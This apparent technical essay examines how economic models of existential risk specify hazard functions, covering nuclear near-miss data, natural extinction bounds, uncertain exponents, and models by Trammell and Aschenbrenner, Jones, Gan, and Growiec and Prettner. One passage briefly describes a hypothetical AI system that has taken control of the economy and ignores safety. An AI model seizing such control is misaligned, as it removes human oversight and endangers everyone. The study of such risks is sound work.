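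Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to test whether the danger had changed. Engineers estimate the probability that each near miss would have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated rate of core damage. For American reactors, this rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because the American regulator assigned Three Mile Island a probability of 1, which the researchers think overcounts it. Even so, the estimated rate of core damage fell much more than the rate of accidents in general, which is the reverse of what the cost data suggest. Different measures of danger in the same industry can therefore have very different elasticities.

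Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues attribute the fall to retrofits and to lessons from the accident. They also mention the Swiss plant at Beznau, where spending $500 million on protected safety systems greatly reduced the estimated risk of core damage. Retrofits like this are the best available evidence about a technical hazard function, because engineers can estimate the risk at the same plant before and after spending a known amount. A series of retrofits at one plant could show whether the elasticity was constant.

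Newer work gives little reason to expect a smooth curve. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, found that accidents are not independent of one another when less serious ones are included. When they let the rate vary over time, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown more than it did in simpler models. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, attribute 95% of the risk to exogenous factors, those outside the system. They calculate that new designs aimed at these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years across the world's reactors. More years of routine operation would presumably not protect a plant from a tsunami its designers failed to consider.

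### When the first failure is the last

Many of these dangers fell because people saw the damage and changed what had caused it. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette list examples from nuclear power. After an experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control, designers had to ensure that a reactor's chain reaction weakens as its power rises. The Windscale accident of 1957 led to the principle of several barriers against a release of radiation. After Three Mile Island, operators trained on full simulators of their control rooms. After Fukushima, designers moved towards plants that can keep cooling for long periods without mains power.

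In Duane's formula the failure rate falls with hours of testing, but only because failures occur and engineers repair their causes. In the example above, it took about 15 failures to cut the rate to a sixth. A civilisation cannot learn from extinctions in this way, because the first would end it, so a modeller should not copy q into a hazard function for existential risk.

Near misses and smaller disasters, such as false alarms of nuclear attack, escapes of viruses from laboratories and ordinary pandemics, are still useful evidence because they happen more than once. They may show how often one layer of protection fails and how much that rate falls when governments spend more. It is harder to work out from this how often all the layers would fail together. Engineers have models of reactors with thousands of components, but nobody has a comparable model of civilisation. Even for reactors,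 Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that about 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the regulator's models.

The evidence that people respond to danger applies only partly to existential risk. Road deaths and dirty air harm many people every year, so voters can notice a problem and demand action long before it becomes intolerable. The existential hazard rate could double without anyone dying, and the response would then have to come from people who trusted an estimate. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model responds automatically. Dangers that governments reduced before many people had died would be a closer comparison, but there are probably too few of these to estimate an exponent.

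## Where a single exponent breaks down

Even if the hazard rate from each danger to humanity were a power function of technology, their sum would not be, because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI presumably have different elasticities. The elasticity of the total is the average of the individual elasticities, weighted by each danger's share of the hazard. Suppose today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year has two equal parts, one with an elasticity of 0 in technology and the other with an elasticity of 2. The elasticity of the total is 1 today, but it rises towards 2 as technology advances and the second part outgrows the first.

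| Technology relative to today | First hazard | Second hazard | Total | Prediction with a single exponent of 1 | Elasticity of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.05% | 0.003% | 0.053% | 0.025% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.85% | 0.4% | 1.88 |
| 16 | 0.05% | 12.8% | 12.85% | 1.6% | 1.99 |

The single exponent underestimates the hazard in the past as well as the future. On logarithmic axes, a sum of power functions with different exponents always curves upwards, so a straight line tangent to it today lies below it everywhere else. How sharply it curves depends on how far apart the exponents are. If they were 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 0 and 2, the total would be 0.404% when technology had quadrupled, and the single exponent would be good enough for almost any purpose.

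### The slowest-falling hazard

When several hazards are falling, humanity's chance of long-term survival depends mostly on the one that falls most slowly. Suppose today's hazard is 0.1% a year, split equally between two sources with overall elasticities of −1 and −0.02, and growth is 2% a year. The first source shrinks by 2% a year and adds 0.025 to cumulative risk. The second shrinks by 0.04% a year and adds 1.25, so the chance of surviving forever is 28%. Someone who observed only the total hazard would see it falling by about 1% a year and, assuming that rate continued, would calculate a 91% chance.

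A part of the hazard that is too small to notice today can determine whether civilization survives in the long run. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is proportional to Ax². Suppose we add a second term that equals 1% of today's hazard rate and is proportional to Ax, which is consumption. The planner can lower this term only by cutting consumption. By my calculation, consumption would stop growing at about 50 times today's level and the hazard rate would stay at 0.05% a year, so the chance of surviving forever would be zero instead of 65%.

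The best reply is that a planner responds to the total hazard. If every hazard has a β larger than its own α, and γ is above 1, consumption can keep growing while all of them fall, and the result that humanity may survive still holds. The total falls more slowly than the β of most hazards would imply. With one hazard at β = 87, another at β = 2, and α = 1 for both, the total eventually falls by 0.4% a year, as if all of it had β = 2. The reply does not cover a hazard whose β is no larger than its α, and nobody has checked this condition for each hazard separately.

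Demographers have long modelled human mortality by adding separate hazards. The Siler model, which *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) analyses, adds a hazard from immaturity that falls with age, a constant background hazard, and a hazard from senescence that rises with age, so no single power of age could describe all three.

When a paper's introduction lists several dangers, a model with one exponent for all of them is suspect, especially if the exponent comes from evidence about only one. For example, nearly all the spending behind the β of 87 goes to pandemics, which make up about a sixth of the assumed risk. If that spending does nothing about the other dangers, giving up 5% of consumption can remove at most 17% of the hazard, but the formula with β = 87 gives a 99% reduction.

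### A hazard that never goes away

The power function δ̄A^αx^β goes to zero as x does, so it rules out by assumption the extreme case of a slow-falling hazard, one that does not fall at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep this assumption in their generalised model, where the man-made hazard rate would be zero if society devoted all its capacity to safety.

Natural dangers are the obvious candidates for a floor. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humanity has survived to estimate how high the natural hazard could be. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and a constant yearly extinction risk of one in 870,000 would have given it only a 10% chance of surviving that long. A higher rate would have made survival even less likely, so they treat this figure as a probable upper bound. Using only the 200,000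 years of *Homo sapiens*, the same reasoning gives a bound of one in 87,000. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving those 200,000 years would have been about one in a million.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 49% | 0.08% | About 10^−31 | 0 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 89% | 32% | 0.001% | 0 |
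| 1 in 870,000 | 99% | 89% | 32% | 0 |

Survivorship may bias these bounds, since only the descendants of survivors can calculate them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which a species must pass some further step, such as language, before it can study its own past. If that step can happen early by chance, correcting for the bias raises their bounds by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived a high risk would usually have passed the step quickly and so have a short history. If the step always took nearly 200,000 years, however, our survival so far would be almost no evidence about the risk. They think that is implausible, and point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

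The fossil record of other species is broadly consistent with the bound, except in its strictest version. The highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 per year, which is somewhat above the strictest bound of one in 870,000. I would treat that strictest figure as a reasonable guess and the looser ones as safer limits.

### What the discount rate hides

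Trammell and Aschenbrenner deal with natural risk by moving it into the discount rate. If r is the planner's impatience, n is a constant natural hazard and S is the chance of having avoided a man-made catastrophe so far, the planner's expected utility is

∫ e^(−rt) e^(−nt) S u(C) dt = ∫ e^(−(r+n)t) S u(C) dt.

The natural hazard n has exactly the same effect as extra impatience, so the planner's ρ is r + n. At one in 870,000, n is about 0.0001% a year, which is negligible next to a ρ of 2%. It would matter a great deal to a planner with no impatience, because n would then be the only reason to discount the future.

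This is legitimate as long as "survival" means only that humanity never destroys itself, as it does in their model. They say in a footnote that a natural catastrophe would eventually end a humanity that avoided destroying itself. At the strictest bound, that would take at least 870,000 years on average, so the distinction doesn't matter for most purposes.

The same algebra works for any constant hazard, but it is much more misleading when the hazard is man-made. For example, a permanent hazard of 0.01% a year from great-power rivalry raises ρ in the planner's problem only from 2% to 2.01% and hardly changes the chosen path of x. A modeller who included this hazard only in ρ could still report a chance of survival of about 65%, although the chance that humanity never destroys itself would be zero.

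Some dangers are hard to classify as natural or man-made. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and warn that modern conditions can amplify natural ones. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. They calculate that a natural disease could carry a yearly extinction risk above one in 1,000 only if modern conditions had raised the danger at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the strictest bound. Nearly all of such a risk would be man-made, so it belongs in the hazard function.

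One good reply to the problem of floors is that a floor may not be permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ignore the possibility that technology reduces natural risk, and note that including it would only strengthen their main results. Asteroid deflection might reduce natural risk, if it did not create worse dangers, and so might settlements too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. If the natural risk started at one in 870,000 per year and fell by 0.001% a year, it would add only about 0.11 to cumulative risk over all time.

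The second reply is to consider survival to a given date instead of survival forever. With any floor, the chance of surviving forever is zero at every speed of growth, but acceleration can still change the chance of reaching a given date. The simulated ten-year leap removes 0.011 of man-made risk, which makes humanity about 1.1% more likely to reach a date in the far future, whether or not there is a floor.

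Readers can check whether a model has a floor by setting safety effort to its maximum and seeing how much of the hazard rate remains. If the floor is missing, it is likely to be in the paper's definition of its discount rate.

### Exponents that move

The elasticity can also change over time, even for a single danger with no floor. One of the stronger objections to Aschenbrenner's 2019 model is that today's safety technology may be much less effective than what comes later. Suppose that consumption and safety spending both grow by 3% a year and that the elasticity in consumption, ε, is 0.4. The elasticity in safety spending, η, is 0.3 for the next century and 0.5 after that. The hazard rate rises by 0.3% a year from 0.1% to 0.135%, and then falls by 0.3% a year. Cumulative risk is 0.12 in the first century and 0.45 afterwards, which gives a 57% chance of survival. An economist who measured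 today's exponents perfectly but assumed they would stay constant would conclude that catastrophe was certain.

If η varies with time, the proportional change in the hazard rate depends on the units used to measure H. Suppose that H is 100 and η rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The hazard rate falls by 60%. If the same spending were measured in units a thousand times smaller, H would be 100,000 and the hazard rate would fall by 90%. The proportional change is independent of units only when the exponent is constant. A modeller who wants the elasticity to change has to specify the slope at each level of H and add up the changes, as in the example above, so that the curve stays continuous as its slope changes.

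When a single invention makes the hazard rate jump, the measured exponent depends on how much history the modeller includes. If one weapon raises the hazard rate tenfold and nothing else changes it, the measured α is 3.3 over a period in which technology doubled, 1 if it grew tenfold, and 0.5 if it grew a hundredfold. The true elasticity is zero before and after the invention and undefined at the moment it occurs.

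Researchers can test whether a single exponent holds by estimating it over two different periods of history and comparing the results. If a paper gives only one estimate, the reader can at least check whether the model applies it beyond the range of technology it was estimated from.

### Bostrom's urn

In Bostrom's urn of inventions, the discrete version of the problem, the balls that destroy civilisation are black. If draw number i has a probability p_i of being black, the chance of surviving n draws is

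(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's function for transition risk can be read as drawing balls from an urn, with each unit of A as one draw. If ζ = 1 and there is no policy, a constant α is then an assumption about how the share of black balls changes as more are drawn.

A smooth curve can describe the risk of such sudden events, because nobody knows in advance which ball is black, and a probability can rise smoothly even when the event itself either happens or does not. The curve is a poor description of inventions that humanity survives but has to live with, such as nuclear weapons. Once such an invention exists, people know that the hazard has jumped, and the average over everything that might have happened is no longer the right number. If a hundred future inventions each have a 10% chance of adding 0.01% a year to the hazard rate, the total will probably be fairly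 close to the expected 0.1%. If only one invention has a 10% chance of adding 1%, the expected increase is the same, but there will most likely be no increase.

The urn may also run out. Suppose it holds 1,000 balls and there is a 50% chance that one of them is black. The risk of the first draw is 0.05%. Each white ball drawn makes it more likely that there is no black one, but also leaves fewer places where a black one could be, and the second effect is stronger. The risk per draw therefore rises to 0.1% by the last ball, then drops to zero because there is nothing left to invent. The elasticity of the risk in the number of draws is close to 0 at the start, 0.33 halfway through and 1 at the end. Humanity's chance of surviving all the draws is 50%. A power function fitted to the first 900 draws would show the risk rising but give no indication that it would soon fall to zero.

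This example requires a last invention, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that A grows without limit. Neither assumption is obviously right. Their argument for faster growth doesn't depend on a constant exponent, at least for state risk.

### Exponents that nobody knows

A modeller who accepts a constant exponent must still choose its value, and the estimates are extremely uncertain. Averaging over the possible hazard curves and calculating survival from the average curve gives the wrong answer.

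If the overall elasticity of the hazard rate in technology is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0, with a hazard rate of 0.1% today and technology growing 2% a year, cumulative risk is 0.25 in the first case and infinite in the second. The chance of surviving forever is therefore 78% or zero, which averages to 39%. Averaging the two hazard curves instead would wrongly imply certain extinction, because the average hazard never falls below 0.05% a year.

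| Years | Survival if the elasticity is −0.2 | Survival if it is 0 | Average survival | Survival from the averaged hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 37% | 58% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 0.005% | 39% | 0.6% |
| Forever | 78% | 0 | 39% | 0 |

For a single century the mistake is invisible. Over longer periods it grows, and it always makes survival look less likely than it is.

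The averaged hazard is wrong because it keeps giving half the weight to a world that has probably already ended. If humanity is still here in a thousand years, the chance that it lives in the safer world will have risen from 50% to 68%, and after ten thousand years it will be above 99.9%. The right weights are the chances of having survived so far:

δ = (p₁S₁δ₁ + p₂S₂δ₂) / (p₁S₁ + p₂S₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the initial probabilities of the two worlds and S₁ and S₂ are the chances of surviving to the date in question. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) uses the same formula for a mixture of two kinds of lifetime. One kind has a constant hazard and the other a rising one, yet the hazard of the mixture falls at first and ends at the lower of the two long-run rates.

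The effect is large for forecasts of ordinary length if the yearly risk is high enough. The blog post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* compares two ways of extending a 5% yearly chance of nuclear war to a century. If the 5% is certain, the chance of avoiding war is 0.6%. If it is a first estimate that should fall with each peaceful year, the chance is 17%. With more realistic inputs, the chance of a war within the century is 76% by the first method and 57% by the second.

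Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the idea to people who value later rewards less because those rewards may never arrive. If the hazard is constant but unknown, their discount rate should fall with delay. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, the chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1 + kt) when the possible hazard rates are exponentially distributed with mean k. With a mean of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 9%, compared with about one in 22,000 if the rate is known to be 0.1%.

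These examples concern the size of the hazard, and uncertainty about size matters less than uncertainty about the exponent. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that if a constant hazard rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, the effective hazard eventually falls as 1/t. Survival also falls as a power of time if the true hazard rises as a power of time. But the chance of lasting forever is still zero, because it is zero for every possible rate above zero. Ord finds that the long tail disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does in a growth model with α = 1, no policy and 2% growth. In that model, uncertainty about δ̄ alone would make the effective hazard level off at 2% a year.

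An unknown exponent is different because some of its possible values make cumulative risk finite. Suppose the overall elasticity could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1 with equal probability. The central estimate, zero, implies certain extinction, but the average chance of survival across the range is 16%. The chance of surviving forever cannot exceed the probability that cumulative risk is finite. Someone who assigns only a 10% probability to the safer world in the table should put the chance of survival at about 8%. This estimate depends mostly on the initial probability, for which there is very little evidence.

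The effective hazard can fall without the world getting safer. Ord stresses that the change is in the observer's knowledge, not in the thing observed. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* describes a population in which each person carries some number of constant risks. The people with the most risks die first, so the survivors' death rate falls even though nobody has become safer. An economist who fitted a negative exponent to such a curve would credit technology or policy with an improvement that never happened.

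A single survival figure calculated at central parameter values is a warning sign. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 65%, which they offer as an illustration, is one such figure. A reader who accepts it but sees a one in five chance that β is no larger than α should lower it to 52%. A table showing how the result changes with each exponent is more useful, provided the reader averages the survival probabilities and not the exponents.

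## Testing the conclusions with other hazard functions

Varying the exponents shows how far a result depends on their values. To test whether the result depends on the power function itself, a modeller has to replace that function with another. The new function should give the same hazard rate today, and preferably the same elasticity, because otherwise the effect of a different hazard level can be mistaken for an effect of the function's shape. The modeller then solves the model again and checks whether each earlier conclusion still holds.

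With γ above 1, the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner has five conclusions worth checking:

- Society eventually gives up a growing share of what it could consume.
- Consumption keeps growing anyway.
- The hazard rate tends to zero.
- It falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever.
- Faster growth lowers cumulative state risk.

### Conditions that replace the power function

In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner run this test on a whole class of functions at once (their Propositions 4 to 7). They keep γ above 1 and let technology follow any path that rises without limit. The hazard rate can be any smooth function of A and x that meets four conditions:

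1. It is above zero whenever people consume anything.
2. It tends to zero as x does, and also as A does.
3. A 1% rise in x changes it by at least as much as a 1% rise in A.
4. It is convex in x, so each further sacrifice for safety removes no more hazard than the one before.

(The December 2024 version prints "concavity" in the list of conditions, but its text and proofs need convexity.)

**Consumption growth.** Imagine that people hold consumption at some level C while technology advances without limit, and that all the extra capacity goes to safety. Let r(C) be the hazard rate that remains in the end, and r′(C) its slope. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's test uses the ratio

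R(C) = C^γ r′(C) / (ρ(γ−1)),

which compares the harm from slightly higher consumption with the pleasure it brings. If R is at most 1 in the limit of very high C, consumption grows without limit. If R is above 1 there, it does not.

They add that a more patient planner might end growth where an impatient one would continue it, because a lower ρ raises R, but their own conditions rule this out. By convexity, r′ never falls as C rises. If r′ is above zero at any level of consumption, C^γ therefore drives R to infinity whatever the discount rate, and if r′ is zero everywhere, so is R. Whether growth ends depends only on whether unlimited safety technology could remove all the danger of a given level of consumption.

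A power function with α equal to β fails this test, because technology cannot lower the hazard rate at a given C. If both are 1, with the simulation's other parameters and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, the planner would let consumption grow for about 50 years and then hold it at 2.8 times today's level. The hazard rate would then stay at 0.28% a year, so humanity could expect to last about another 350 years. Growth would stop at any discount rate, and halving that rate would lower the plateau to 1.9 times today's consumption.

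**A hazard rate that tends to zero.** For any smooth hazard function, a planner who is giving up some consumption satisfies

C^(1−γ) = v × x × (slope of the hazard rate in x).

As consumption grows without limit, x times the slope therefore has to fall to zero.

Condition 2 connects this statement about the slope to the conclusion about the hazard rate itself. A convex curve that starts from zero is never higher than x times its slope, so if that product goes to zero, the hazard rate does too. If the hazard rate has a floor of f, the same reasoning shows only that it falls to f, even though the planner still gives up more and more and consumption still grows. The optimistic result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of zero hazard at zero consumption, which has nothing to do with wealth or the planner's preferences.

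The conclusion that the sacrifice grows is less robust than the conclusion that the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that x tends to zero only if the elasticity of the hazard rate in A, at a constant x, stays above 1 − γ, which is −0.5 in the simulation. If this elasticity eventually settles at −1, the hazard rate falls by 2% a year without any sacrifice, and a rich enough planner stops giving up consumption altogether.

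They also prove that the planner gives up nothing in the distant past, when people were so poor that, in the model, humanity's future is worse than extinction. They concede that this takes the model too literally.

**Survival.** A hazard rate can tend to zero and still add up to infinity. Since the hazard rate is at most C^(1−γ)/v, it falls faster than 1/t if consumption grows sufficiently faster than

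t^(1/(γ−1)).

The threshold is t² if γ is 1.5, t if γ is 2, and t¹⁰ if γ is 1.1. Exponential growth in consumption eventually outpaces all of these. If consumption grows more slowly than the threshold, and the elasticity in x has an upper limit, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

A small change to the original function shows how this can happen. With α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard rate is δ̄C²/A, so at a given level of consumption every doubling of technology halves it. Suppose that technology protects people less and less with each doubling:

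δ = δ̄C² / log(1 + A).

This function meets all four conditions. Consumption grows without limit and the hazard rate tends to zero. But with γ = 1.5 and exponential growth in technology, consumption grows only as t^0.4, and the hazard rate falls as t^(−0.2), or 13% each time the elapsed time doubles, so cumulative risk is infinite. The elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to technology, at constant consumption, drifts slowly towards zero instead of staying at −1 as in the original function, and this is enough to remove any chance of surviving forever.

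**Acceleration.** The results about faster growth, including those for infinite cumulative risk, hold for every function in the class. The proof requires only that faster growth shortens the time spent at each technology level and that a more valuable future never makes the planner less careful.

The effect of acceleration on risk can still depend on how a paper defines acceleration. Raising the technology level by a fixed percentage is the same as skipping some years only when growth is exponential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a society that nearly stagnates for 99 years, then grows exponentially and reaches its turning point in year 100. If α is 1 and the hazard rate is 0.1%, raising technology by 2% at the start adds about 0.002 to cumulative risk during the stagnation. It later saves one year of growth at 2%, which reduces cumulative risk by only about 0.001.

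### Very effective first sacrifices

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's variant with extremely effective first sacrifices is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^(β−1) [1 − (1−x)^φ],

where φ is between 0.5 and 1. (They call it ε.) Setting φ to 1 gives the original function. The elasticity in x is

β − 1 + φx(1−x)^(φ−1) / [1 − (1−x)^φ].

With β = 2 and φ = 0.6, this is 10.6 when society gives up 0.1% of its possible consumption, 5 at 1%, 2.8 at 10% and 2.2 at 50%. It approaches 2 as x approaches zero.

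The planner's early behaviour changes, but the long-run growth rates stay the same as in the original simulation. The planner gives up something as soon as the future has any value, and the hazard rate rises and falls smoothly as the sacrifice grows. This smooth rise and fall requires a suitable φ. If the first sacrifices are too effective, x may drop quickly from the outset, and if they are not effective enough in the right range, the hazard rate may fall even while society is poor.

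The variant can also reconcile a β of 2 with the estimate of 87 from Shulman and Thornley's budget. With φ at about 0.4, giving up 0.064% of consumption removes 5.4% of the hazard, which matches their figures, yet the elasticity still approaches 2 for large sacrifices. This value of φ is slightly outside the range Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, so the early path might differ from theirs. But with this variant, the same evidence fits a hazard rate that eventually falls by either 0.4% or 0.98% a year.

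### Hazards that rise slowly with consumption

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI system that has taken control of the economy. Its values were fixed before anyone realised that consumption adds to the danger, so it spends nothing on safety. A power function would make the hazard rate grow exponentially along with consumption. They use two gentler functions instead. One is logarithmic,

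δ = κ log C,

with an elasticity of 1/log C. The other is bounded,

δ = δ_max [1 − e^(−(C−1)/L)],

where L is 20,000 in their calculations. Its elasticity is (C/L) / (e^((C−1)/L) − 1), which falls towards zero once C is well above L.

Unlike the exponent of a power function, both elasticities depend on the units of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set C to 1 at the level where life is only just worth living. Their results seem to imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on this scale. At that level, the elasticity is 0.09 for the logarithmic function and 0.25 for the bounded one, which has already reached 90% of its ceiling.

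| Consumption relative to today | Hazard relative to today, power function with exponent 1 | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 1.11 |

Extinction is certain under all three functions, but its timing is very different. For consumption that starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, Growiec and Prettner find that the logarithmic hazard gives humanity an expected lifespan of

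√(π / (2κg)).

With κ = 0.001 and growth of 30% a year, the expected lifespan under the logarithmic hazard function is 72 years. If the hazard rate were 0.001 × C, it would be 17 years. Quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan under the logarithmic function.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what hazard a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. With γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the highest acceptable ceiling is about 0.009% a year. It is 0.004% if AI brings growth of only 5%. They conclude that the planner never accepts the logarithmic hazard. Strictly, though, some small κ must be acceptable, because growth has some value and a tiny hazard does almost no harm. The limit, calculated in the same way as today's consumption, is a κ of about 0.000004, or a starting hazard rate of 0.004% a year.

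These limits are so low mainly because of the scale of consumption. At 47,000 units and γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. If it were worth 4, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner would accept a constant hazard of nearly 0.8% a year, almost 90 times as much. Most of the difference in how much risk the planner accepts in the two papers comes from the utility function rather than the hazard function.

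Growiec and Prettner's AI system makes no effort to limit the danger. Suppose instead that a planner faces the same hazard functions and can limit the danger only by holding consumption down. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation parameters and a hazard rate of 0.1% today, a planner facing the logarithmic function stops consumption growth at about 77 times today's level, where the hazard rate is 0.3% a year. If the hazard is bounded and already near its ceiling, holding consumption down achieves almost nothing, so the planner lets consumption grow without limit and the hazard stays where it is. Unlimited consumption therefore doesn't always come with vanishing risk. The proof linking the two required a convex hazard function, and both of these functions are concave.

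### Spending that can remove only part of the risk

Jones's function for AI safety spending, from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, has a similar limit on the safety side, because in his main case spending can remove at most half of the risk. If s is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

δ₀ (½ + ½ × 2^(−s)).

The elasticity of Jones's function in s rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. Suppose that the value of humanity's future doubles relative to a year's GDP, and ignore the fact that large cuts in consumption hurt more than small ones. Under a power function with η = 0.3, optimal spending rises by about 70%, however high it already is. Under Jones's function, once spending is worthwhile, optimal spending rises by exactly one year's GDP. A very rich society would therefore spend a much smaller share of its wealth on safety than the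 power function implies, because it would soon have removed nearly all the risk that money can remove.

Long-run survival is still possible in Jones's paper, even though spending can't remove half of the risk. As *The Economics of p(doom)* points out, Jones treats the development of advanced AI as a single gamble, so the remaining risk occurs only once. If the unprotected risk is 1%, full spending leaves a 99.5% chance of survival. If a modeller instead applied the function to a yearly hazard rate of 0.1%, spending could not reduce the rate below 0.05%, so the chance of surviving a thousand years would be at most 61% and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

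### Safety knowledge that takes time to build

In Gan's model of 18 months of AI progress, safety knowledge builds up over time. Let F be the capability of the best model and S the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard rate is

δ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S).

The term h(F) is state risk, and k(F) dF/dt is transition risk. The hazard's elasticity with respect to safety knowledge is −S, so its magnitude grows as knowledge accumulates. The elasticity with respect to speed is the transition risk's share of the hazard, which is one half in Gan's full-speed scenario.

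Without safety research, faster progress lowers total risk in this model too. Safety research can reverse the result, because knowledge depends on how long people have worked on it as well as on how capable the models are. A short pause in capability research lowers total risk if

mA > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is here the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

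At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. A month's pause therefore prevents about 0.119 of hazard and adds about 0.002. It would be worthwhile even if safety research were only a fortieth as productive. Late in the period, the existing model is very dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent, so from month 15.9 onwards a pause at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than good. A year-long pause that begins at the start and moves capability researchers' computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

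The best time to pause depends on assumptions that a hazard function of A and x doesn't include. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time is still the start. If half of all safety knowledge also becomes obsolete over the period, the best time moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

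Suppose the hazard rate is a power function of safety knowledge instead of an exponential one, with an exponent of −1.5 and an initial stock of knowledge equal to one year of research. A month's pause at the start would still reduce the hazard near the end of the period, when most of the danger occurs, by about 5%, so early pauses would still be worthwhile. This conclusion comes from the assumption that knowledge builds up over time.

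Gan's conclusion about regulation is more fragile. Safety knowledge has to cut the final model's hazard 57-fold to meet a regulator's ceiling. With the exponential function and all computing power devoted to safety, this takes 17 months, which is within a 30-month limit for the whole period. With the power function, the stock of knowledge has to grow about 15-fold. That takes roughly five years, so the regulator could not keep both the ceiling and the time limit.

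### Pollution that outlasts its source

Gan also mentions an older literature in environmental economics, going back to the 1970s, in which the probability of catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls. Pollution is the natural example. Suppose that the hazard rate depends on the stock of pollution P, with a constant elasticity of 2:

δ = δ̄P².

Suppose also that 1% of the stock breaks down each year and that emissions have long grown by 2% a year. This year's emissions are then about 3% of the stock. Cutting them by 10% lowers the hazard rate by about 0.6%, so the elasticity of the hazard rate with respect to this year's emissions is 0.06. A modeller who estimated the effect of safety policy from one year's data would conclude that the policy hardly works, although the same cut made every year would eventually lower the hazard rate by 19%.

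Making the hazard rate depend on a stock of pollution also weakens the assumption that hazard is zero at zero consumption. If all emissions stopped today, a hazard rate of 0.1% would fall by 2% a year as the pollution broke down, and the chance of surviving forever would be 95%. If the pollution never broke down, the hazard rate would stay at 0.1% and that chance would be zero, even if consumption fell to zero.

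The case for speed can fail here as well. In one example, society passes through two dirty stages of development with a clean one between them, and each dirty stage quickly adds the same amount of pollution. One such batch causes a hazard rate of 0.1% when it is new. Cumulative risk is 0.137 if the clean stage lasts 100 years and 0.161 if society rushes through it in 50, because more of the first batch remains when the second arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's proof does not cover this case, since the hazard rate depends on the past as well as on present technology and policy.

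### Conclusions by functional form

The results in the table are for γ above 1, exponential growth in technology and a planner who responds to the danger. In the pollution rows, yearly emissions are also assumed to be a power function of A and x, with β above α. The last column gives the effect of moving faster along the same path of technology.

| Hazard function | Does consumption keep growing? | Does the hazard rate tend to zero? | Chance of surviving forever | Effect of moving faster |
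|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power function, β above α | Yes | Yes | Above zero | Lowers risk |
| Power function, β equal to α | No | No | Zero | Cannot make survival possible |
| δ̄C²/log(1 + A) | Yes | Yes, but too slowly | Zero | Helps only if growth becomes far faster than exponential |
| Very effective first sacrifices | Yes | Yes | Above zero | Lowers risk |
| Redundant safeguards | Yes | Yes | Above zero | Lowers risk |
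| Logarithmic in consumption | No | No | Zero | Cannot make survival possible |
| Bounded in consumption, near its ceiling | Yes | No | Zero | Cannot make survival possible |
| Jones's spending function, as a single gamble | Not modelled | Yes, once the gamble is over | Above zero | Not modelled |
| Jones's spending function, as a yearly hazard | Yes | No | Zero | Cannot make survival possible |
| Gan's safety knowledge | Not modelled | Yes, by assumption, after the 18 months | Above zero | Raises risk for most of the period |
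| Pollution that breaks down | Yes | Yes | Above zero | Can raise or lower risk |
| Pollution that never breaks down | Yes | No | Zero | Cannot make survival possible |
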